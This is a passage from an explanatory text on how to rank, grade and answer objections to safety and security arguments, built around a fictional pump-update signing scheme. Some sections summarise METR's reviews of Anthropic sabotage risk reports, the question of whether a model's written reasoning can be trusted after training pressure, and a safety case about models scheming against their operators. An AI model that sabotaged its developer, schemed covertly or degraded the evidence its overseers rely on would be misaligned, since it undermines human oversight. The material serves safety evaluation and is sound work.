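| Revision within five days | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Offline within one day | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| The three claims are enough to establish the seven-day limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
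| Confidence in the seven-day limit | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Refuting the detection objection would raise confidence by 0.08, and refuting the shutdown objection would raise it by 0.03. (Without rounding, the increases are nearer 0.07 and 0.02, which doesn't affect the order.) The team gives the detection objection a 0.75 chance of being sustained and an effort of 0.6, and the shutdown objection 0.65 and 0.8. With all the weights set to 1, the scores are:

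detection: (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38

shutdown: (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85

The team would therefore investigate detection first. That seems right, but impact barely affected the order. Leaving it out gives 1.25 and 0.81, and so the same order. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact figures are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and they advise teams to test how sensitive the order is to the weights.

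Changing the weights won't fix every problem with the formula. Because it adds probability to impact, an objection that is almost certainly true but makes no difference can rank first. A misprint in the signing procedure, with a probability of 0.9, no impact and an effort of 0.1, would score 9. Multiplying probability by impact would reduce that score to zero. The weight on effort doesn't affect the ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a short-staffed team may care more about effort, but to make effort count for more, the team would have to change the formula itself, for example by squaring the effort.

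The formula also combines the chance that an objection is right with the benefit of finding that it is wrong. In the example, the gain of 0.08 comes only if investigation refutes the detection objection, which the team thinks has a one in four chance. Otherwise, the developer has to change the system or the argument. A team deciding what to investigate would do better to ask how bad it would be if the objection were true and nobody had looked. The three inputs are still worth writing down, because an engineer can dispute "effort 0.8" but can't see from a ranking alone how anyone arrived at it.

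### Seven claims at 99.3%

A confidence of 0.17 is far too low for anyone to release a system. Barrett and colleagues therefore asked how sure the developer would have to be of each of the seven figures it had assigned in order to reach 95% overall. If the seven are equally certain and independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the chance of another, the answer comes from:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993

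Being 95% sure of each of the seven parts would make the developer only about 70% sure overall. The developer needs to be 99.3% sure of every part, including predictions of how quickly people will notice a new type of attack. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult. The seven parts come from one small fragment of a much larger case.

Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. If each of seven parts has a doubt of 0.7%, the total doubt is at most 4.9%, so confidence in the whole is at least 95.1%. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but this lower limit holds however the parts are related. Confidence in the whole also can't exceed confidence in its weakest part. With seven parts at 99.3%, it is therefore between 95.1% and 99.3%, and assuming independence makes little difference.

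Assuming independence matters much more when the claims are weak. The doubts in the original example add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is zero, and the weakest figure sets an upper limit of 0.6. The product, 0.17, is correct only if the claims are independent. They probably aren't, because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget and a team. A budget cut could weaken all three at once.

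When an argument needs every claim to be true, multiplying the claims' probabilities tends to give too pessimistic a result if they share causes, because the failures coincide. When a design relies on backups, the same method gives too optimistic a result. Suppose each of the pump company's three keys has a 1% chance of theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is about 0.03%. If there is instead a 1% chance that a flaw in the shared library exposes all three, the chance is 1%, more than thirty times as high. Someone who scores each key separately will miss this difference, however carefully they estimate the 1%.

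Objections can also depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues note that one objection may be more likely to be true if another is, that a single test may settle both, and that repairing one may make the other irrelevant. They acknowledge that their formula can't represent any of this. A team can still account for some of these dependencies by asking which objections share a cause and investigating that cause first. For the pump company, a review of the key-holders' laptops and software would provide evidence about the shared library, the stolen keys and the email attachments at once.

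Another problem is that the product falls whenever someone adds a claim with any doubt attached, so a developer who admits an assumption will get a lower figure than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to adjust for this by hand, though that makes the result harder to reproduce. These figures are useful for deciding what to work on next, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a system. A company that rewards a high figure will encourage its engineers to keep quiet about their doubts.

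### How METR graded Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, METR, which went on to work inside several AI companies in 2026, published a graded list of objections to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for formal safety reports that it expected to have to produce later.

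METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and sample data from earlier assessments of the model. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

Early on, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to roughly match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR published the assumptions but was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers.

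A checklist like this saves reviewers a lot of effort, because they can't investigate every way a company's evidence might mislead them, but it also makes the review depend on the company's honesty and knowledge. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview is weak evidence, particularly as Anthropic had found the interview candidates by asking for volunteers.

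A follow-up question was more productive. Reviewers use a model's written reasoning as evidence about its aims, but this evidence is less reliable if training has rewarded or penalised what the model writes there. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The corrected information supported one of the most serious objections in METR's final review.

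No scoring system would have ranked this objection near the top beforehand, because the only estimate available was the mistaken answer. But the question took METR very little effort to ask, and much of the argument depended on the answer. When a company gives a reassuring answer about an assumption this important, reviewers should probably ask how it knows, even if they have no particular reason to doubt the answer.

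METR sorted its objections into those about the reasoning and those about whether Anthropic had provided enough information. It then graded each by its effect on the report's key conclusion that the risk was very low.

| Grade | Effect of the objection |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant | Creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion |
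| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

A minor objection was that Anthropic had not said which evidence mattered most, so readers couldn't tell which results would change the conclusion if they proved wrong. A significant one was that Anthropic had not explained its judgement of how complicated a model's actions would need to be for two of the nine routes to sabotage that the report considered. METR thought the risk from those routes might depend on that judgement.

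An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report and answered other points in conversation or in writing. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original ones. METR could drop an issue because Anthropic had found better evidence or merely because it had written a clearer sentence, and readers can only tell which by looking at the individual issues.

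METR agreed that the risk was low. It never graded objections by the effort needed to settle them, which was reasonable because it did not have to schedule Anthropic's work. Its grades show only whether an objection matters for a particular model. METR was less worried about some weaknesses in the argument because Claude Opus 4, the main model under review, had limited abilities. The same weaknesses might be critical for a more capable successor, so a company that reuses an old list of objections should grade them again.

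### What the 2026 reviews changed

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) introduced the label "resolved by private correspondence" for issues that Anthropic had settled by supplying information that did not appear in the report. METR also noted where such information had reduced an issue from significant to minor.

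For example, METR initially graded as significant its objection to the information about whether the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan the tasks. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic provided more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced the objection to minor. Without the note explaining the change, a reader of the public report would have seen the original gap graded as minor and might have thought METR was being lenient.

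METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report it received on February 11 and one of the revision Anthropic sent on March 3. In the second, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that correspondence had already resolved. It also raised its grade from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient" for the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's four main claims, that a model trained with the company's current methods was unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR recommends that readers use the first version. Publishing both versions is an improvement on 2025, when the public learned how many issues had been removed but not what they were. Doing so also gives a company a reason to write a better first draft, since criticism of that draft will be public.

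Some answers made METR more worried about other things. Anthropic told it privately that one experiment had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance on a worrying task was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less concerned about that task but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. A scoring method that treats objections as independent would have recorded only the reduced concern about the task.

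METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), another review from that spring, covered the risk that AI might automate research, including research on AI itself. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%, so even that answer could not show that the risk was very low.

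Five of the 16 had first given a less sceptical answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR graded this miscount as a significant issue, then removed it from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR graded the small sample as only a minor issue. That grading makes sense, because asking a hundred employees to choose between the same answers would still not have shown that the risk was very low.

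METR gave nothing in this review a critical grade, but this is weak evidence of the quality of Anthropic's argument, because METR also relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a field of research. METR wrote that without this evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the response had not reassured it. An objection that defeats an argument can therefore get a middling grade because the reviewer has other reasons to believe the conclusion. Reviewers could avoid this confusion by giving two grades, one for the argument as written and one for the decision.

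The separation matters most when outside evidence will soon be unavailable. Months of uneventful public use can support a conclusion about a model already on sale, but not about one the company has not yet released. Next time, a decision might rest solely on an argument that METR was able to excuse in April.

A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. METR's November review drew on far more evidence. In it, METR disputed the warning threshold but still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. The same evidence was thus a large problem for the conclusion about the threshold and a small one for the conclusion about catastrophic risk, so a severity grade means little unless the reviewer names the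 conclusion it refers to.

More access did not always make grading easier. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's wider assessment that autumn had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### Whether two people would give the same score

METR's grades are one organisation's judgement, and another reviewer might have drawn the line between minor and significant elsewhere. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the best-known attempt to make such judgements uniform. It rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network and whether they need to log in first, and a formula calculates the score from the answers.

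Fixed questions don't guarantee the same answers. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who use the scale and found that they disagreed about common types of vulnerability. When some of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, many gave a different severity. A score with a decimal point can therefore look much more precise than the judgement behind it. Objections to an unbuilt design are probably harder to score than these known types of software flaw. The experts who marked machine-written defeaters for Rohlinger and colleagues agreed only moderately at best, even on a three-point scale.

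Disagreement matters only if it changes what someone does. In the cyberattack example, the shutdown objection scores 0.85 when the team estimates its effort at 0.8. If a colleague puts the effort at 0.45, the score rises to 1.51 and it moves ahead of the detection objection. Nobody has a good way to tell 0.45 from 0.8 in advance, so the order of these two objections is less certain than it looks from the scores.

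The pump company could have two people score each objection separately and compare the results before averaging them. If one rates the bribery objection as severe and the other as trivial, they may be thinking of different attacks, such as a bribe alone and a bribe combined with a stolen key. In that case, ten minutes of conversation would help more than a better formula. When scores are close, the company can treat them as a tie and start with the objection that takes the least effort to settle.

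CVSS also measures how severe a vulnerability is, not how much it matters to a particular owner. A flaw that lets an attacker stop a device might get the same score in a pump controller and in an office printer. A water utility would want to fix the pump controller first, but the scores would not reflect that priority even if every scorer agreed on them.

### When objections cost almost nothing to write

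All these methods assume that somebody has time to read and score each objection. The open-source project curl, a data transfer tool that a vast amount of other software relies on, shows what can happen when that time runs short. For years the project ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported real vulnerabilities. Then people began sending in reports written by language models, and many were fluent, detailed and wrong. The small group of maintainers had to investigate each one before rejecting it. In January 2026 the project ended the payments, mainly to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports, whether or not a machine had written them.

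The trouble arises because an objection can take much less work to write than to check. Someone who spends two days on a report has a reason to make sure it is correct, but someone who generates fifty in an afternoon loses nothing if 49 are wrong and still collects a bounty for the fiftieth. Ending bounties removes this incentive to submit guesses, but it also gives skilled people less reason to spend their weekends looking for real flaws.

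Many weak reports can also defeat a ranking that divides by effort. Suppose a machine-written report has a 5% chance of being right, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of only 0.04, because an engineer can usually dismiss it quickly. It scores 1.5 by the formula of Barrett and colleagues, ahead of both objections to the AI developer's seven-day limit. Two hundred such reports would all rank at the top of the list and together take ten times as much work as the shutdown objection, which would still rank at the bottom.

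If the pump company invites reports from the public, it should keep them separate from its chosen reviewers' objections and set aside a fixed number of hours a week for them. It could ask each sender for something an engineer can run, such as an update file that a controller wrongly accepts. It should still consider reports that don't include this, but it should read the ones that do first, because their senders have done some of the checking themselves.

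Reading only a random sample of the reports could miss all the valid ones. If 26 of 200 reports were valid, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The company could have a language model do the first sorting, but models judge objections unreliably, so people should regularly read some of what it rejects.

As models improve and more machine-written reports turn out to be right, maintainers waste less time on false reports but have more real flaws to repair, which usually take much longer to deal with. The company would then need the ranking to decide which valid objections its engineers can leave until next month, so the ranking would depend more on severity and less on the probability that an objection is right.

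## Answering an objection: refute it, repair the design, narrow the claim or accept the risk

Once the pump company knows which objections to deal with first, it must choose an answer to each one, or abandon the design if no answer works. Designers tend to pick the easiest answer, which is reasonable if it meets the standard for that kind of answer.

### Refuting an objection

To refute an objection, designers have to undermine something its argument depends on. Repeating their reasons for trusting the design does not do this. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn against simply denying a reviewer's denial of a claim, which only returns the discussion to the original claim. They advise designers to dispute a specific point in the reviewer's supporting argument.

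A dispute over RYDE, a signature scheme that NIST was then considering as a standard, is an example of this kind of refutation. In July 2025, Sauerbier Couvée, Weger and Wachter-Zeh announced an attack in *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2*. The attack involved solving a system of equations, and they relied on a rule of thumb about those equations to estimate how much computation it would take. After corresponding with RYDE's designers, they conceded that the rule needed correcting and that the attack would succeed only some of the time. They had not yet worked out how often, so they could no longer support their estimate.

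The refutation invalidated the estimate of how much work the attack would take, but not the idea behind the attack. If such an attack worked one time in ten and the attacker could retry, it would take about ten times as much work, which cryptographers would consider a small increase. Anyone who refutes a premise should therefore check whether a weaker one would support nearly the same objection.

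One objection to the pump updates was that the key-holders' software and the controller might read the same file differently. Even if engineers tested a million odd files and found no difference, an attacker would need only one file that they had missed. The company would do better to simplify the format until there is almost nothing to interpret, though this would be repairing the design rather than refuting the objection.

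### Repairing the design

A repair should stop the whole class of failure that the reviewer's example belongs to. It should also withstand an attacker who knows about it, and it should not introduce a worse weakness.

The obvious repair for the replay objection is a version counter, which stops a controller from going back to lower-numbered software but doesn't stop it from installing a flawed version that is newer than its own. Suppose a controller is running version 10, and the company has released version 11, found a serious flaw in it and released version 12. An attacker who controls the network can block version 12 and deliver version 11. The controller accepts version 11 because 11 is higher than 10, and now has a flaw it didn't have before.

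The reviewer had objected that an attacker could install an old signed update with a known flaw, and version 11 is such an update. The counter only prevents a controller from returning to an earlier version, which is the case the engineers had in mind. To cover the other cases, the company could put an expiry date in each signed file, as The Update Framework does. If files expire after 30 days, the attacker has at most 30 days to use version 11. The controllers then need a reliable clock, since an attacker could send them the wrong time. The company also has to re-sign its current release before each expiry date.

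The person testing the repair should preferably be someone other than its designer. They should know exactly how it works, because a serious attacker eventually will. A tester might ask what happens if a typing error gives an update the highest number the counter can hold. The controllers would refuse every later update, so the engineers should limit how far the number can jump at once.

Instead of having every key-holder use the same signing library, the company could give each one software from a different developer. A flaw in one library would then expose only one key, which the design can withstand because a thief needs two. If each library has a 1% chance of such a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance of losing at least one key rises from 1% to about 3%, but losing two becomes far less likely, so the change is worthwhile.

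But the flaws are probably not fully independent. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Different libraries may also get their random numbers from the same operating system. The company also has to generate new keys, because the old library may already have exposed any key it used.

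Using separate software makes the file-format objection worse, because more programs have to read each update the same way. The company can avoid this by varying only the code that makes signatures and keeping one simple program for reading files. Engineers can easily miss such a conflict if they answer objections one at a time.

The remaining two objections also call for repairs. The company could let controllers replace their public keys when they receive a message signed with separate recovery keys, which it keeps offline. If the ordinary signing keys could authorise the change, a thief with two of them could lock the company out permanently. To resist attacks by quantum computers, the company could use SLH-DSA, a US standard signature method that does not rely on elliptic curves or lattices. flyingpenguin's *NIST Announces Third Round Post Quantum Signatures* calls SLH-DSA large and slow.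 Its signatures are roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but that hardly matters to a company that signs a few large files a month.

Some repairs raise objections as serious as the one they answer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of RobotCorp, a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Its safety argument had assumed that oversight of the agent could be treated like oversight of people. The team withdrew this assumption, because an AI works much faster and produces much more, and replaced it with stricter controls. Two of the defeaters they then listed were about these controls. One, which they rated as highly severe, was that several controls might fail for the same reason. The other was that one control had no established practice to compare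 it with. Both defeaters were still unresolved.

### Narrowing the claim

Designers can also answer an objection by claiming less. Rushby illustrates this with the claim that Socrates is mortal. If a critic asks for evidence, the claimant can redefine "mortal" as living no more than 200 years and offer historical records of human lifespans. The narrower claim is still enough for most decisions that depend on how long Socrates will live.

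The pump company could likewise narrow its main claim to say only that a controller never goes back to older software. The version counter would support this claim. But a water utility needs to know whether an attacker can install software with a known flaw, and the narrower claim would leave that question open.

Whether a narrower claim is enough depends on who relies on it. HAWK was a signature scheme whose specification claimed several protections beyond preventing forgery. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim. Some of the claimed protections concern attackers who register a public key of their own choosing, and HAWK's reference software hardly checked such keys. Dropping the claim would not affect the pump company, whose controllers accept only keys the company chose, but it would matter a great deal to a service that lets strangers register keys.

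RobotCorp had a similar difficulty with a safety case from Google DeepMind. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its operators) in any deployment inside Google. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion of damage. That claim might be enough for Google's own decision, but RobotCorp doesn't have Google's oversight, and a robot can kill someone while causing far less than $1 billion of damage.

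Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether an argument holds only because someone has narrowed the boundary of the system. The designers should also tell everyone who relied on the broader claim that it has changed. If the company still says in its brochure that controllers install only approved software, the utilities will keep relying on a claim the engineers have abandoned.

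### Accepting the risk

Only some doubts are acceptable. Rushby distinguishes incomplete evidence from undermined evidence. Tests are always incomplete, and a company can decide how many are enough. But if it tested the wrong version of the software, the results have no value as evidence, and it would be a mistake to call this a small remaining risk.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set a condition for accepting a doubt. Designers have to consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating it as acceptable, together with the worst possible consequences if they are. The combined risk must be below a threshold. Because small risks add up, Bloomfield and Rushby use four categories:

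| Category | Meaning | What the designers do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | Eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep track of the total |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | Accept the group |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts together are still below the threshold | Accept them |

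They write that ten minor doubts might be fine but a hundred would not. The right threshold depends on the system and on who could be hurt, so someone with authority over the decision has to set it.

For the pump company, the most difficult risk is an attacker who steals one key and bribes another key-holder. The company can pay its key-holders well and check their backgrounds, but it cannot rule out bribery. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone steals a key unnoticed, and a 1 in 50 chance that the thief then finds a key-holder who will take a bribe. The risk is 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 0.3% over fifteen years of service. These numbers are guesses, but a colleague can dispute them more easily than the word "unlikely".

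A 0.3% chance may still be too high if the worst consequence is malicious software in every pump. The company could first limit the damage by making each controller wait a random time of up to a week before installing an update. Staff might then notice the first failures and warn the utilities before most pumps were affected. The delay would also slow urgent repairs, so the company has to decide which danger is greater. It can then accept whatever risk remains.

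The record should state the risk and the estimate, and name the person who accepts the risk. That person needs the authority to spend money on reducing it, and should not be one of the key-holders. The utilities would bear most of the loss, so they should know about the risk too.

The record should also specify what will trigger a review. RobotCorp's safety claim expires after three months, and if the company switches to a new version of the AI model, it has to revalidate the claim before the agent can add code again. It is sensible to schedule reviews as well as tie them to events, because regular reviews can catch gradual changes that nobody would otherwise notice. The pump company might review the bribery risk every year, and immediately if a key goes missing or a much larger utility starts buying its controllers.

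### When to abandon a design

Designers should abandon a design when an objection invalidates its underlying principle, or when every repair would remove the advantage that made the design worth choosing. NIST's long search for encryption and signature methods that can withstand quantum computers has produced examples of both.

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret encryption keys. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. SIKE also published where the map sent certain points, so that both parties could compute the same key. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to another round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that this extra information could be used to find the map. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, and for the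 largest in less than a day.

Choosing larger numbers could not make SIKE secure, because the computation needed to attack it grew too slowly. SIKE's designers told people not to use it. Other researchers have since proposed versions that disguise the published points, but these need much larger keys, and small keys had been SIKE's main attraction.

Rainbow, a signature scheme, relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. It stacked layers of UOV, an older and simpler scheme, to make keys and signatures smaller. In February 2022 Ward Beullens exploited the layers to recover a key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The attack becomes much harder as the scheme grows, so a larger Rainbow might have been safe, but it would have lost most of its advantage over UOV. NIST did not standardise Rainbow.

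Rejecting everything that resembled the two broken schemes would have been a mistake. Methods based on the same kinds of mathematics are still being considered. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists SQIsign, which uses isogenies, along with UOV itself and three related schemes, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA. Beullens helped to design MAYO. SQIsign doesn't publish the kind of points that made the attack on SIKE possible, and its newer versions use mathematics from that attack to run faster.

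In early 2026 Le, Bros and colleagues, in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported a serious attack on SNOVA. It cut the estimated security of one version from 310 bits to about 181, so breaking that version would take about 2^181 steps instead of 2^310. NIST advanced SNOVA in May anyway. It must have known about the attack, because four of the seven people who reported it are NIST staff who helped write the selection report, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026). NIST presumably thought that the designers could fix the problem by changing the scheme's parameters.

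HAWK was also among the nine, but it lasted only until July. Straznickas and Weis (2026), both at Anthropic, found a hidden symmetry in the lattice behind each HAWK key, which roughly halves the size of the problem an attacker has to solve. The Hacker News (2026) reported the estimated cost of recovering a key:

| Version | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
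| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack is still impractical against the two larger versions. However, even at its lowest security level, NIST requires that an attack take about 2^143 operations, and HAWK-512 no longer meets that requirement. HAWK-1024 does, so the team could have offered it for the lowest level. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), larger parameters would have eliminated HAWK's advantage in speed and size. Encryption Consulting reports that the team withdrew HAWK on July 29.

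After other researchers found one symmetry that broke the original assumption behind HAWK's security argument, the scheme's designers amended the assumption to allow for it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a symmetry of the key's lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. Their attack used another symmetry of the same class, which the amendment had not covered.

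Work on a design can continue after its designer accepts that it shouldn't be used. Smith-Tone (2023) reported in *OFFICIAL COMMENT* that 3WISE, a newly submitted signature scheme, fell short of its security targets. Its submitter agreed that it was insecure but left it in the competition so that others could learn from attacking it.

The two-of-three scheme depends on its three key-holders not all failing together. If all three report to a manager who can order them to sign, neither a version counter nor different software will help. The company would have to find independent key-holders or give up the scheme.

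### When someone attacks the answer

An answer is itself an argument, and a reviewer can object to it. Rushby borrows an example from philosophy in which you see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, so you believe that Tom is a thief. Tom's mother says that he is away and has an identical twin, which undermines your belief. But she has dementia and there is no twin, so your original reason stands.

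In a long review, people can lose track of which arguments still stand. Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) gives a rule for working this out using only a list of the arguments and a record of which ones attack which. The table shows four arguments about the version counter.

| Argument | Content | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No return | A controller never goes back to older software | Nothing |
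| Replay | An attacker can resend an old signed update | No return |
| Counter | The controller refuses lower version numbers | Replay |
| Power cut | A power cut resets the stored number to zero | Counter |

The first step is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only Power cut. An argument is then acceptable if the arguments already accepted attack all of its attackers. Replay qualifies, because its only attacker is Counter, and Power cut attacks Counter. No return doesn't qualify, because nothing accepted attacks Replay. Writing *F*(*S*) for all the arguments that a set *S* defends in this way, the calculation is:

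*F*(∅) = {Power cut}

*F*({Power cut}) = {Power cut, Replay}

*F*({Power cut, Replay}) = {Power cut, Replay}

The set has stopped growing, so the calculation ends. The result, which Dung calls the grounded extension, does not include the company's claim. The engineers answered the replay objection, but the reviewer defeated their answer and so revived the objection.

Suppose the engineers now store the number in memory that keeps its contents without power. This adds a fifth argument, which attacks Power cut and has nothing attacking it. Power cut falls, so Counter stands again and defeats Replay, which restores the company's claim. One new argument at the end of a chain can change the status of every argument before it, so a company should recheck the whole chain whenever someone adds to it.

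Sometimes two arguments attack each other, as when one laboratory finds that the new memory keeps its contents, another finds that it doesn't, and each blames the other's equipment. Dung's cautious rule accepts neither result, so nobody can rely on the counter until a further test settles the matter. Under his more permissive approach, each result belongs to a different defensible set of beliefs. The owner of a water pump should probably prefer the cautious rule, though the permissive approach may suit a debate.

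The rule doesn't depend on the content or strength of the arguments. An unanswered objection therefore counts as a success even if it is foolish, and so does an unanswered reply. People still have to judge whether each attack is any good before they list it.

### Several levels of doubt in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, also allows defeaters to attack other defeaters, but it is stricter about what counts as an answer. A challenged claim stays unsupported until investigation shows that the defeater is false. The same rule applies to the defeater's own claim if a second defeater challenges it.

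Under these rules, casting doubt on an objection is not enough to rescue a claim. An engineer might answer the power-cut objection by saying that the reviewer's test looks unreliable. In Dung's framework that reply would defeat the objection if nobody challenged it. In Assurance 2.0 it would only make the objection unsupported, which still leaves the original claim unsupported, so the engineer has to show that the number survives a power cut.

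Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a light. The case that the light works is that the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. A reviewer objects that these checks are insufficient, because any of the three might soon fail. The designers reply that the bulb is a long-life LED, which refutes one part of the objection. But nobody has investigated how long the switch and wiring will last, so the objection remains open and the claim that the light works is unsupported.

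The better answer is to admit that the objection has merit. The designers can restate the claim to cover a definite future period, then supply evidence for all three parts. They then mark the objection as addressed and keep it on file.

The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence. The designers must have considered every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. They may still accept risks that meet the conditions for acceptance. The designers can stop once they meet this standard, though people will disagree about which doubts are credible.

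### Whether a refuted objection should raise confidence

In Assurance 2.0, refuting an objection only restores the design's earlier status and doesn't earn it more trust. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) disagree, writing in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that confidence in a claim increases every time someone resolves a doubt about it.

Diemert and colleagues give the example of a data-sorting routine that might contain a defect. They would have moderate confidence that it has none if engineers had inspected and tested the code, and high confidence if the engineers had also produced a mathematical proof.

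The two views are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. Let *c* be someone's confidence in a claim, and let *f* be the chance they had already allowed for a particular flaw that would make the claim false. If an investigation shows conclusively that the flaw is absent, then:

new confidence = *c* ÷ (1 − *f*)

Suppose the company is 90% confident in its updates and sees an 8% chance that the signing library is flawed. Ruling out the flaw raises its confidence to about 98%. If it had seen only a 0.1% chance, ruling out the flaw would barely change its confidence. Refuting a far-fetched objection therefore adds almost no confidence, however much work it takes.

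Now suppose that the company was 90% confident because nobody had thought about the library. When a reviewer points out the 8% chance of a flaw, confidence should fall to about 83%. Refuting the objection brings it back to 90%. The engineers have made progress, because they now have a reason for a figure that was previously too high, but they are no more confident than when they started.

The stricter treatment in Assurance 2.0 seems safer for deciding whether an argument is complete, because designers can't improve their position by collecting objections that are easy to refute. The view of Diemert and colleagues is more useful for deciding which evidence to gather next, because ruling out a flaw helps most when people seriously expect to find it.

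## Weak answers that pass for adequate ones

By now the pump company's engineers have written an answer beside every objection. A good answer disproves something the objection depends on, fixes the whole class of failure, openly narrows the claim, or accepts a risk that somebody has estimated. Bad answers can look similar, and people who want a project to go ahead have little reason to read them closely. The table shows how the engineers might word eight common bad answers.

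| Weak answer | How an engineer might put it | A question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the burden of proof | "Prove that the attack would work" | What evidence do we have that it's safe to go ahead? |
| Answering a different claim | "Nobody could steal two keys", in reply to the build-server attack | If this reply is true, does the objection still stand? |
| Treating survival as proof | "We've sent out updates for ten years without trouble" | How close have we come to failing, and would we have noticed? |
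| Patching the reported instance | "We've blocked the old update that the reviewer sent" | What else would fail for the same reason? |
| Relying on authority or numbers | "Our key-holders are very experienced, and it's 99% safe" | How did anyone arrive at that figure? |
| Using a model outside its tested range | "The simulation shows that the controllers can cope" | How does this case differ from the ones used to check the simulation? |
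| Citing an untested safeguard | "A key-holder would notice a strange file" | Who has tried to get past it, knowing how it works? |
| Paperwork in place of analysis | "That's in the hazard log" | What did anyone learn or change as a result? |

### Reversing the burden of proof

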